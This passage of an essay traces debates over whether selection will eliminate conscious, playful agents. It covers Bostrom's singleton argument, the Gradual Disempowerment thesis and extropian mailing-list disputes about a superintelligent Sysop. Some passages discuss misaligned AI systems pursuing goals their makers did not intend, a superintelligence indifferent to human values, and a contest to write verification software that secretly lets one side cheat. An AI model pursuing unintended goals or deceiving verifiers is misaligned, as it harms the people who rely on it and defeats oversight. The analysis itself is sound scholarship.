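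The saver also has to start spending at some point, or she differs from a maximiser only in her intentions. If rivals are still growing when she does, her share starts to fall immediately. And although a thousand years of drudgery followed by a billion years of music may be excellent overall, it is bad for anyone who exists only during the drudgery.

Christiano took the danger of changing values seriously. Parents cannot copy their values into their children, and a foundation has to hire new staff, so its values gradually drift back towards those of the people it can hire. He thought both problems came from the limits of human reproduction and might disappear if each generation of machine intelligences could choose the values of the next. But he admitted that values could change in important ways during the transition to such machines. He put the chance that people would handle this well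 at over 50 per cent but below 90 per cent.

A reader asked whether agents that kept their values could compete with short-sighted rivals that did not. Christiano answered that a competitor who cannot reason about the future is weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. That exception is quite large, because a patient saver has more to lose from a sudden attack than someone who has been spending her money all along. The reader replied that the value-stable agents people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs. If so, keeping one's values would be a disadvantage much like leisure, and selection would act against it in the same way.

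Some rivals also have an advantage that a saver cannot copy. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) imagined "locusts" that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which a saver would not do because she wants to have the galaxy afterwards. Two ordinary rivals who are wasting resources in a race would each prefer an agreement to slow down. A locust has no use for such an agreement because it wants to burn the resources.

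How much this matters depends on whether settled places are easy to defend. One reader of the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence would be easier than attack, and concluded that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith was surprised at how confidently people made such claims about war in space, which nobody has fought. Hanson thought weapons able to destroy an oasis from a distance might require few resources, even if conquering it would require many.

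The saving argument refutes the claim that competition must favour agents who care only about growth, but it gives much weaker support to trust in the market. Christiano expected a good future because he thought most people's long-term wishes were altruistic, and he guessed that altruists would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. He did not expect self-interest alone to achieve this. He wrote that without people who set out to make the future good, almost all resources might go to "automation that doesn't experience anything", which is very close to Bostrom's first scenario.

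### When the economy no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raised the same worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming uploads or starships. They asked what would happen if AI systems slowly became better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, even if none ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues thought that markets and governments have served people fairly well because both have depended on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to pay for labour. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. Votes and boycotts help too, but Kulveit and colleagues thought this dependence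 might matter more. They thought people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

More had said that people prosper in a market by supplying what others want. That could remain true in an economy run by AI, but the customers would increasingly be AI systems buying energy and computers. In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while their share of all spending shrinks towards zero, much as the eudaemonic agents' share did in the growth example. Kulveit and colleagues still considered this an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards anything they chose. In the harsher version, measured wealth is high, but AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

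This also suggests how Bostrom's fear about property could come true. Owners rely on governments to protect their property, and a government that lived off taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compared such a government to states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on their people and tend to listen to them less. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated ones might not. Redistributing the profits would help people pay their bills, but they would rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them.

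Owning capital might not be enough either. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs even though no revolution confiscated their estates. But most of them went on living very pleasantly, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose their influence than that they will lose their comfort.

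*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes them as assuming, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption. This assumption matters because, in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues used as an illustration, wages rise at first but collapse before AI has taken over all the work. If progress stalled before the collapse, workers could end up better off than they were at the start.

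*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects more directly. It agrees that governments might neglect citizens whose work had lost its value, and that power could then pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But it sees little reason to think that these people, including the leaders of the dominant states and the top AI companies, would lose power too unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers had not intended.

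Carlsmith's distinction between doing work yourself and having it serve your values helps explain this reply. Parents who hire a guard to protect their children don't do the guarding, but the guard's work still serves what they care about. Similarly, people could stop working altogether while AI systems earned money and fought off rivals on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that owners who insist on supervising their AI systems closely will lose to owners who don't. That is probably true, but if the systems reliably do what their owners want, an owner can stop supervising them closely and still pursue her aims.

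The objection therefore refutes the claim that everyone would lose control, but it doesn't make the libertarian reply much more comforting. Secure property would protect a small group of owners, who could have as much music as they liked. Most other people would have little property and no work to sell, so they could keep their leisure only if the owners, or the governments the owners controlled, chose to pay for it.

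## Does steering evolution require a single world power?

If people can't count on markets to keep conscious, playful lives going, they could try to decide for themselves what evolution favours. Bostrom saw that they could either prevent agents that care only about growth from existing, or change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents do at least as well as their rivals in some part of the economy. He thought that prevention could play only a minor role, and that changing the fitness function would require a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level and no external competitors.

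### Why not stop maximisers from arising?

Random mutation would be fairly easy to stop. Engineers could encrypt the control system of a self-replicating machine, so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering it. Parents could scan embryos for unwanted mutations, or use cloning to avoid the usual reshuffling of genes.

But agents also change through growth, learning and enhancement. An upload who buys better memory and concentration might become indifferent to her friends because of the combination, even if neither enhancement would have had that effect alone. To rule this out, a society might have to ban personal experiments and keep its institutions unchanged. Bostrom thought such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself, and extropians would have objected even more strongly because self-transformation was one of their principles.

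Prevention would also come too late, since Bostrom assumed that some people already alive would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure. It would require removing them from the population, and he saw no way to do this that was both practical and ethical. He reserved prevention for cases where the harm was clear and preventing it required little sacrifice, such as a law against building powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human values.

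### Taxing drudgery to pay for music

Bostrom thought it misleading to describe a change in the fitness function as helping the weak, because who counts as weak depends partly on how people set up their society. A songwriter who goes hungry in a country without copyright might grow rich from the same songs in a country that has it.

A government could ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but it would lose the work that hired modules do best. Bostrom preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents. People would still hire modules where the gains were largest, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive. It could also limit what non-eudaemonic agents may own.

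Bostrom worried only about agents that would reduce the total room left for eudaemonic life. He did not want to get rid of all maximisers, since most might be harmless and many would be useful, as other species are to humans.

The growth example shows how a tax could work. Suppose that the eudaemonic agents, whose wealth grows by 9 per cent a year, and the maximisers, whose wealth grows by 10 per cent, each own half of everything. The government takes 5 per cent of the maximisers' income and pays it to the eudaemonic agents, who save it. This lowers the maximisers' growth by half a percentage point and raises the eudaemonic agents' growth by the same amount. Both groups' wealth now grows by 9.5 per cent a year, so each keeps its half.

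If the eudaemonic agents own a share $s$ of all wealth, the tax rate $\tau$ that keeps them there solves

$$0.09 + 0.10\,\tau\,\frac{1-s}{s} = 0.10\,(1-\tau), \quad \text{which gives} \quad \tau = \frac{s}{10}.$$

A society that wanted to reserve a tenth of its wealth for eudaemonic agents would need a tax of just 1 per cent. The whole society would then grow at a rate of $0.10 - 0.01s$, which is below 10 per cent by the amount its eudaemonic members spend on music, friends and games.

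### Selection between societies

Suppose a neighbouring society consists only of maximisers and levies no such tax. It grows at 10 per cent a year, while the society that protects its musicians grows at 9.5. If they start equally rich, the taxed society owns about 9 per cent of their combined wealth after 460 years and 1 per cent after 919. The tax has stopped selection among that society's own members, but selection between the two societies still favours the maximisers.

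Bostrom argues that steering evolution requires a singleton, or single world power, because a local power that favours eudaemonic agents would give up some productivity and lose ground to powers that don't. In the long run it would become marginal, die out or abandon the policy. It might even abandon the policy at the start if it foresaw this outcome. A singleton would have no competitors, so it could accept lower productivity.

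The more a society tries to protect, the sooner the pressure becomes serious. If eudaemonic agents owned a hundredth of a society's wealth, the society would grow at 9.99 per cent, and its share of total wealth would take about 46,000 years to fall from a half to 1 per cent. Among uploads in an economy a hundred times faster, the same fall would take 460 years. A modest reserve for music could therefore last a long time without a world authority, provided that richer neighbours left it alone.

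### A noncoercive world government

Bostrom had been discussing singletons on the extropians list for years before he published this argument. In September 1998 he reminded subscribers that he had defined a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition", constrained only by nature and by standards it sets for itself. When Yudkowsky associated the idea with a world without competition, Bostrom replied that a singleton could choose to contain "a tooth-and-claw ecology". He also predicted, in what he called the "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton would form before long.

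That November he told the list that he was still looking for a really good definition. He wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that the idea had more to do with avoiding global waste, such as the race for the stars in Hanson's paper, than with having a single mind. The idea did not specify a singleton's goals, which could include letting humans and posthumans pursue their own aims without coercion.

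Peter McCluskey, who had argued with More about the evolution of wings, thought "noncoercive world government" would be a good name for this. He added that the words sounded odd together, probably because it would be hard to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires. Bostrom replied that being free from coercion does not mean getting everything one wants. He wrote that if people lived as uploads, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or rob one another, or for one group to forcibly stop others from joining communities of their choice. Yudkowsky later proposed something similar, a superintelligence he called the Sysop.

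Bostrom's answer resembles the agoric computing that More admired, with people in place of programs. Libertarians could hardly object to the absence of theft in such a world for uploads, though they might distrust whoever built it.

However, such a world would be a market with perfectly secure property, and it would not steer evolution. Maximisers would still outgrow everyone else, and concert lovers could still lose interest in concerts. To change the fitness function, the singleton would also have to tax people who had harmed nobody, which is coercion under More's principle of self-ownership. McCluskey's doubt therefore applies more strongly to Bostrom's 2004 proposal than to the one McCluskey was answering.

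### Does the single power need a ruler?

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave a fuller definition. A singleton must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a powerful enough machine would qualify.

A moral code that everyone follows might do so too. Bostrom imagined a code that requires its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Suppose some uploads trade only with people who rest on Sundays. While there are few of them, a tireless worker can ignore them. Once they include most of her customers, she does better by resting too, and then her suppliers have more reason to rest. If people could check on each other well enough, the code might spread to everyone and last. Nobody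 would be in charge of it, so it would also be a spontaneous order in More's sense.

Bostrom claims that only a singleton could control evolution, but a singleton need not be a world government in the ordinary sense. Any arrangement that coordinates the whole world and prevents anyone from defecting counts as one. His claim rules out control of evolution in a world where some societies steer and others opt out.

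In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats coordination among many powers as an alternative to world government, and gives an example from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, to avoid exhausting their waters, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day everyone moved along by one spot, so they all got a turn at the good ones over the year. The fishers watched for cheats themselves, and no outside power enforced the scheme.

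A fisher in Alanya could see whether somebody else was in his place, but powers light years apart could not watch each other so easily and might have to trust machines to do it. Assadi discusses the idea that rivals could jointly build robots to enforce a treaty, but doubts that they could be sure of what they had built. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software that would seem to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads honestly while secretly letting one side cheat. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

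Assadi also considers a world in which defence is much easier than attack. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them until ocean navigation improved. A society that nobody could conquer might likewise keep its musicians while its share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. But strong defences would protect only what it already held, and faster rivals would still claim most of the unowned stars. Some eudaemonic life could therefore survive without a singleton, but it would be much harder for people to decide what happens to everything else without one.

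### Who may make the rules?

More did not object to enforcement as such. In *Order Without Orderers*, he gave international institutions a role for as long as states exist: restraining aggression between them and promoting free trade and movement. He also accepted that people may deliberately create the conditions for a spontaneous order. His example was an artificial ecosystem, set up by people who hope that useful new forms of life will evolve in it but don't know what they will be. He thought such an ecosystem might have a "meta-purpose" even though nobody had designed the results. A steered economy would be similar, since its founders would want it to keep producing conscious, playful lives but would not decide who lived them or how.

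Hayek, who strongly influenced More, discussed the need for an authority at greater length. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek (1964) wrote that even a spontaneous order needs an organisation to enforce its rules. When everyone tries to earn a higher income, some kind of order results, but he thought a good one also required morals and law. He compared using such rules to growing a crystal, where people can create the conditions for it to form but cannot place each molecule.

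Hayek also argued, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), for an international federation that could stop states from harming their neighbours. Its powers would be mainly negative, chiefly the power to forbid. His argument partly supports a singleton that prevents conquest, though he warned against trying to include the whole world at once. It gives less support to a singleton that taxes maximisers, because a society that merely works harder than its neighbours has not harmed them in the sense he meant.

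Hayek also held that the rules of a spontaneous order must be general and must not assign a status to particular people. A tax on outsourcing passes this test, since anyone who hires an arithmetic module must pay it. But Bostrom also suggested separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents. An official would then have to decide which kind of agent each taxpayer was, and that decision would affect the taxpayer's taxes.

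The subscriber Greg Burch reported in 1996 that many extropians thought private law could more or less replace the state. Replacing the state would make steering very difficult, for the same reason that competition between societies does. A protection firm that taxed its hardest-working customers to pay for other people's concerts would lose those customers to a firm that did not.

Private law could still favour one way of life over another. In 1997 Hal Finney pointed out to the list that private law need not be libertarian. He imagined a devout Muslim majority that wanted everyone to stop for prayers. Nonbelievers could in theory choose a law that let them keep walking, but if the majority felt strongly enough, that law might cost them too much to live under. A majority that loved leisure could presumably make life just as expensive for uploads who never rested. But the majority could do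 this only while it had the money, and the eudaemonic agents end up with 1 per cent of the money in the growth example without a tax.

Extropians had tried out competing legal codes among themselves. The *Cyphernomicon*, a collection of notes from the cypherpunks, who promoted cryptography as a defence against governments, describes the experiment as not very successful.

### What would the authority have to know?

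Planners' lack of knowledge is less of an obstacle to a tax than to a plan. An authority that wanted to protect eudaemonic agents would not need to know the growth rates in the example. It could measure these agents' share of wealth every year, raising the tax when the share fell and lowering it when the share rose.

But the authority would have to know which agents were eudaemonic, and agents would have a strong reason to mislead it. Suppose a few maximisers get themselves classed as eudaemonic by playing music during inspections. They still earn 10 per cent, pay no tax and collect a subsidy worth another half a point, so their wealth grows at 10.5 per cent, while that of real music lovers grows at 9.5. If the impostors start with 1 per cent of the subsidised group's wealth and the rates stay the same, they own half of it after about 460 years. Official statistics would still show the policy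 working, because they would count the impostors as eudaemonic.

The tax would create a new fitness function that favoured whatever passed inspection. Inspectors who could examine minds directly, like the auditors Bostrom imagined, might catch the impostors. They would still need a reliable test of whether a mind is conscious and does things for their own sake.

The authority would also have to decide what was worth protecting, which More believed only individuals' free choices could settle. An authority founded in 1800, for example, might well have subsidised churchgoing and taxed novels. Hayek expected people to improve their rules more by slow, piecemeal experiment than by redesigning the whole system. Assadi argues that choosing the future takes extensive knowledge of the long-run consequences of people's actions, and doubts whether anyone could have it.

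These doubts apply more to an ambitious programme than to a cautious one, which protects fewer things and so needs to know less. An authority can be unsure what the best future is and still be confident that a world without conscious beings would be bad. But protecting consciousness alone would not prevent Bostrom's second scenario, in which conscious workers never stop working. To prevent that, the authority would have to judge which activities make life worth living, and people disagree about that far more.

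Robin Hanson proposes a system called futarchy, in which people settle on measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. A singleton run this way would draw on knowledge scattered among its citizens, as Hayek wanted, but it could not use the markets to choose its goals. Hanson's blog post *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might block all rivals very effectively while its population lived comfortably but dwindled to nothing.

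### A power held in reserve

Bostrom answered such worries by arguing that a singleton could be minimal and intervene late. It could leave its inhabitants' lives almost undisturbed and allow all sorts of novelty. Nobody would have to predict which experiments would go wrong, because the singleton could step in after something turned out to be dangerous. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in their daily lives. He warned against assuming that every singleton would be rigid and meddlesome just because large human bureaucracies often are.

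This removes much of the need for forecasting, but acting late can require much harsher measures than acting early. A 5 per cent tax on the maximisers' income is enough to hold the eudaemonic agents' share at one half. If the authority waited until that share had fallen to 1 per cent, restoring it would mean confiscating about half of everything the maximisers owned. By then they would be rich enough to resist, or to have bribed the authority's officials. Among fast uploads, the decline might take only a few years, so the authority would have to notice and act quickly.

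A single world power would also need the self-restraint to wait. Econlib (2009), an economics website, asked whether a designated final decision maker can defer to a spontaneous order at all. The head of a large company could let its parts largely run themselves, yet most large companies are centralised. One explanation it suggested is that chief executives are biased towards thinking they can do better than decentralised decisions. A machine might lack this bias, but a world government staffed by humans would probably have it.

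Bostrom's minimal singleton would rarely interfere, but it must still be strong enough to defeat any challenger when it does. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek also wanted a powerful international authority, but one whose constitution kept it from using its power beyond its assigned task. He thought people could prevent the abuse of power only by accepting limits that would sometimes prevent good uses too. Late intervention against unforeseen dangers is hard to fit within such limits, because nobody can list in advance everything the authority may need to stop.

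Bostrom suggested that a singleton could enforce its laws over cosmic distances by giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey them and a duty to pass this desire on to any offspring. It could put off settling distant stars until it knew how to do this reliably. Colonists might then be free to change everything about themselves except their obedience, which would be a serious exception for anyone who believed in self-transformation. This approach would also work only if colonists with other desires never arose, which would make it a form of prevention, the strategy that Bostrom had rejected as a general solution.

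### All the eggs in one basket

When one country ruins its economy, others may overtake it, and some of its people may leave. Its reformers can point to more successful countries, and inventions made elsewhere gradually reach it. Bostrom acknowledged that a bad singleton would lack all these protections, writing that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Surveillance and mind control might also let it suppress every internal challenge, and it could then last forever.

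The best argument that trust in spontaneous order provides against a singleton is that people often discover mistakes by comparing their own arrangements with other people's, which they couldn't do in a world with only one. Bostrom replied that a good singleton could preserve many different societies. Those societies could learn from one another about schools or medicine, but they couldn't test whether the singleton itself was a mistake, because all of them would live under it.

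A singleton might also decay without anyone intending harm. Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* compares systems that keep improving with systems that decline. Industries with many competing firms tend to keep innovating, but individual firms grow more slowly as they age, and large computer programs become so tangled that people eventually replace them. Legal codes also grow more complicated, though rulers such as the emperor Justinian have sometimes simplified them. The post leaves open which group a world government would belong to. If a singleton did decay, it would be especially hard to replace, since by definition it can prevent any rival from taking over.

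Bostrom ended *The Future of Human Evolution* with a similar warning. Creating a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, such as the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. Even if only a singleton could prevent the worst outcomes of evolution, he considered what policies people should promote now a separate question. In 1944, Hayek had likewise written that the measures needed to make war altogether impossible might be worse than war itself.

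## How did transhumanists argue over the challenge?

By the time Bostrom finished his paper in 2004, transhumanists had spent six years arguing by email about who or what should control the posthuman future. They usually argued about whether a superintelligence would be good, whether a protector would turn into a tyrant, or whether extropians were callous, and seldom about selection directly. But their answers usually had consequences for Bostrom's problem, even when nobody mentioned it.

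### A surge or a singularity?

In September 1998 the extropians list spent two weeks discussing an idea from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that progress would then become so fast and strange that nobody could know what lay beyond it. He called this the singularity. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and then anyone on the list could join the discussion.

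Max More doubted that superintelligence would change the world overnight. He thought even a very fast mind would have to wait for the results of experiments. It would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would have to work mostly at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which superintelligences would join the economy and gradually speed it up.

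More was applying his trust in spontaneous order to superintelligence. If every mind depends on trading with others, none can dictate to the rest, and nobody needs to build a central power to restrain them. But an economy that absorbs new minds smoothly still selects among them. More also relied on institutions run by people being slow, and that slowness would matter less as faster minds took over more of the work.

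Bostrom's comment argued that people could influence what posthumans would value, because people would create the superintelligences or become them. Posthumans would have the technology to make the world fit their wishes, so someone who knew those wishes could predict a good deal about the world. He called this the "track hypothesis", because once a value became dominant, events would run towards the state of the world that contained as much of it as possible. He did not expect intelligence to correct a bad choice of value. A superintelligence could consistently devote itself to turning the matter of the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a superintelligence.

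Bostrom's prediction holds only if the chosen values last. He thought a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values, and he suspected there might not be several independent powers competing. If there were, selection could override the values their makers had chosen. His confidence that people could shape the posthuman world already depended on something like a singleton.

Hal Finney gave a reason to think that people could foresee the effects of competition too. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand humans. Finney instead gave the example of a butterfly, which understands nothing about people but rightly treats them as large animals to avoid. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans, perhaps by using the principles of selection that Hanson relied on. Both sides of the later dispute need Finney to be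 right, because if posthumans are wholly unpredictable, nobody has grounds to fear how selection will affect them or to trust that a market will benefit them.

Chislenko hoped for a "free-market Society of Mind" in which agents with many different goals coordinated without coercion, but he did not expect it to appear by itself. He wanted research on contracts, game theory and systems of many agents, and he wanted the society to have balancing mechanisms and safeguards. He feared that without such work the future might belong to a fragile "super-Borg", named after the Star Trek creatures that share a single mind. He was readier than More to admit that somebody would have to design the conditions for a good spontaneous order.

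Hanson had hoped that focusing on one person's claim would make the discussion more critical than usual. He gave up on 16 September, just after Vinge explained that his concept did not specify what the posthuman world would be like. Hanson replied that he had been mistaken to expect something definite enough to criticise.

### Would a superintelligence be good?

That December, subscribers argued about whether anyone needed to choose a superintelligence's values. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew what was objectively right, if anything was, so people should create minds intelligent enough to find out. Bostrom objected on 4 December that people already knew some moral truths, for example that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He argued that if it was also good for people now alive to survive and become posthuman, people might have a duty to be careful. He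 felt fairly sure that they ought to wait a year if doing so would dramatically improve everyone's chances of survival.

Yudkowsky replied three hours later that he would not claim to know that torture was wrong, only that there was at least a 90 per cent probability that it was not right. He added that he would still cheerfully shoot the torturer. He also saw no need for people to settle such questions in advance. He argued that if human survival really mattered, superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning and would protect it, and that if it did not, people had no business imposing it on them. He admitted that it would be a serious problem if superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality, but wrote, "I don't see any way of finding this out short of trying it".

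Yudkowsky did not mind when the singularity came, as long as it was within a thousand years or so. But he thought that the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first.

Bostrom doubted that intelligence makes anyone good. Some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he did not see why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. A superintelligence would be able to work out what people meant by "good" but might not care. On 7 December Bostrom (1998) proposed that people define a moral system that placed great value on their survival and on their gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it.

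Yudkowsky thought this was exactly the wrong answer. He warned that a badly drawn definition of "human" might condemn people to live for ever while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom considered the risk slim and suggested reducing it with a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. He said, in stronger language, that people were possibly finished if they got the values wrong.

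Yudkowsky and Bostrom also disagreed about how much anyone could do about the singularity. Yudkowsky compared it to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop and that might run them over if they tried to slow it down. Bostrom wanted to climb aboard before it picked up speed and "try to get into the driver's seat".

Like More, Yudkowsky trusted a process whose results nobody had to specify, but that process was the reasoning of a superior mind rather than exchange among many individuals. If Yudkowsky was right, a superintelligence would see whether conscious, playful lives were worth having and, if they were, would protect them from selection. However, a mind can know what is valuable without wanting it, as a confidence trickster knows what his victim holds dear without caring about it. Bostrom's proposal doesn't assume that knowing what is valuable leads to wanting it, but it requires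 people to write down what matters before they fully understand it, which is close to what More thought no planner could do.

### The charge of social Darwinism

Goertzel objected on moral grounds. In September 2000 he called the extropians' vision of the future "Social-Darwinist", meaning roughly that they would let the winners of a competition inherit the world and leave the losers to their fate. His evidence included Moravec's remark about people being left behind. Chislenko had also once told him, only half in jest, that somebody should meter the air and sell it, and that people who could not pay should be left to suffocate. Goertzel traced Chislenko's idea to More's argument for making the air private property.

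The charge fits Moravec's remark much better than it fits More. More wanted to make polluters pay, and he had written that the extropian version of Nietzsche's superior man would be benevolent. But Goertzel noticed that extropians wrote little about this benevolence. He thought a libertarian could plausibly argue that wealth from new technology will eventually reach the poor, although he believed the argument was wrong. He wondered how seriously extropians took it when they gave it so little attention.

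Four or five years earlier, Goertzel had tried to raise the subject on the list. He suggested that compassion, meaning feeling what other minds feel and acting for their good without asking for anything in return, was an ethical universal, and that complex societies could not have evolved without it. By his account, he got a little abuse and some impassioned refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness as a virtue. Then the others returned to their earlier discussion. Subscribers had to pay after their first thirty days, and Goertzel let his membership lapse.

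Much of Goertzel's essay is about character. He knew Chislenko, who had died earlier that year, as a kind and generous man who gave his ideas away while preaching that money measured value. Goertzel suspected that the extropians' simple certainties had spared Chislenko the ambiguities of dealing with people. He may have been right about his friend, but the psychology of extropians doesn't show how competition among posthumans would turn out.

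Goertzel wanted a "humanist transhumanism" and hoped that compassion would outlive the human body. Bostrom's argument threatens this hope as much as anything More believed. If compassion spread because it held societies together, it will last only while nothing else does so more efficiently. Posthumans who could verify one another's promises might cooperate well without feeling anything for each other. Goertzel wanted extropians to care about the right things, but caring about them would not by itself stop selection from removing them.

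### A quiet reception for existential risks

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2001), which he announced to the extropians list on 12 May, gave transhumanists a more systematic reason to worry. He argued that ordinary ways of managing risk do not work against existential risks. People usually make a technology safe by learning from what goes wrong, but nobody can learn from an extinction. This was a problem for More's hope that individuals would experiment freely and copy whatever worked, although Bostrom did not direct the argument at More.

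The announcement itself seems to have drawn no debate, but some subscribers came to admire the paper, which Bostrom (2002) published the following year in the Journal of Evolution and Technology. In February 2002, Finney discussed what might wipe out the human race within a century. In response, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, recommended the paper as one of the more definitive works on the subject. Finney's own candidates were ecosystem collapse, biotechnology, epidemics, nanotechnology and runaway AI. Because he was listing causes of extinction, he would not have included a world where tireless workers survive without music or friendship.

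Hanson came closer to Bostrom's argument about selection in an unrelated thread five days after the announcement. Subscribers were discussing a conference at which biologists had considered the future of evolution. Sandberg said that in most cases human values, not natural evolution, would determine what became of the biosphere. Hanson was less sure, reasoning that if undesigned evolution selected the values of people's descendants, as in some upload scenarios, natural evolution would determine the biosphere's fate after all.

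Hanson's reply is a serious problem for anyone who, like More, expected human choice to replace natural selection, because selection can also act on the values that guide people's choices.

Hanson had already wondered whether selection would work against leisure. In a post from late 1999 that appears to be his, he suggested that people spend free time together mainly to show who their allies are. He guessed that allies had been worth relatively more to human ancestors in times of plenty, which would explain why people take more leisure as they get richer. He then asked whether the future would belong to those who followed this tendency or those who resisted it, and answered that it depended on how valuable such bonds still were. Leisure might therefore survive selection, a possibility that Bostrom's scenario of endless work rules out too quickly, since a worker with no friends may be at a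 disadvantage wherever success depends on loyalty.

### Protector or overlord?

By late 2001 the Singularity Institute was trying to work out how to build what Yudkowsky called a Friendly superintelligence, one designed to be benevolent. He had called one possible result the Sysop, short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. The Sysop would be a superintelligence built into the world everyone lived in, much as an operating system underlies the programs on a computer. It would enforce basic protections, above all that nobody could hurt anyone else without their consent.

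Some extropians thought this sounded like a ruler. Robert Bradbury, who called himself a "romantic" extropian, contrasted a future in which everyone evolved as fast as they chose with one in which they had to hope for an overlord's favours. He disliked the "court politics" of the second. The Australian writer Damien Broderick proposed calling such a power a Custodian or a Steward, but found the idea "rather offensive" under any name.

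Yudkowsky answered Bradbury on 6 December 2001 that people kept mistaking the Sysop for a tribal chief, who grants favours selectively, either to get something in return or because he enjoys meddling. People distrust powerful minds, he argued, because they have only dealt with human minds, which tend to interfere. A designed mind need not have such desires. He added that Bradbury would still be free to rewire his own neurons under a Sysop, but would have more paths to choose from if he accepted help.

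In a post from SL4 that he forwarded to the list the same morning, Yudkowsky argued that the motives of a superintelligence could protect people as reliably as a law of physics. It would have no interest in people's sex lives, for instance, so its only effect on them would be to stop anyone else from interfering. Another transhumanist, Gordon Worley, had imagined a protecting system that was not conscious. Yudkowsky thought this would frighten people less, because they would see no mind that might act against them, but he also thought it less plausible.

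Yudkowsky was right that a designed mind could lack a chief's motives. But his comparison with physics overlooks that people would have to program the Sysop, unlike gravity, and that a small mistake in its motives might be impossible to undo. Bradbury could have accepted everything Yudkowsky wrote about a well-made Sysop and still asked how people would know they had made one.

Yudkowsky decided that the idea was not worth the trouble. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," he told Bradbury. "Leave the Singularity blank." He said he had never meant it as a plan. If posthumans could remain hostile to one another, he argued, their technology might allow wars that destroyed everyone, and the Sysop was at least one conceivable solution. He called it "a *prediction*, not a *decision*" and said the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether anything like it was needed.

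This argument, in which some Extropians feared the Sysop as a tyrant, was about oppression and did not consider what a Sysop would leave unregulated. A Sysop that only prevented people from harming each other would resemble the night-watchman state that moderate libertarians favour, which only protects people from violence and theft. Like the noncoercive singleton that Bostrom had described in 1998, it would not have stopped tireless workers from outgrowing everyone else, so selection would have continued as it would in a free market without a Sysop.

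### Were transhumanists still libertarians?

On 6 January 2002, Hughes invited the list to comment on *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002), an essay about the list's politics. He argued that transhumanism had grown out of a white, male, affluent American internet culture and inherited a militant form of its libertarianism. To win a larger following, he said, transhumanists should commit themselves to liberal democracy and use government to make new technologies safe, effective and available to everyone.

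Hughes also attacked the idea of the singularity, which he traced to a religious longing for the end of the world. He argued that it appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. In his account, the singularity would elevate a technical elite and most likely wipe out everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied within two hours. People had wished to fly long before the Wright brothers, he wrote, and their stories about angels were no reason to think that an aeroplane could not leave the ground. He argued that anyone who doubted the singularity had to answer the technical arguments for it. He asked whether the Singularity Institute was "knitting sweaters" if the singularity required no collective action. He also denied that extropians dismissed dangers, citing one of their long debates about runaway nanotechnology, in which he had probably been the most worried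 participant. In a separate message, he asked Hughes to remove the words "neo-Nazi" from the abstract because they made one man with a website sound like a movement.

Yudkowsky was right that an idea's emotional appeal is no evidence against it, and Hughes partly conceded this. In the March version of *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) called belief in the singularity "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" among movements that expect a new age. But he kept the sentences about collective action and the technical elite, even though the Institute's stated aim was to make the singularity good for everyone.

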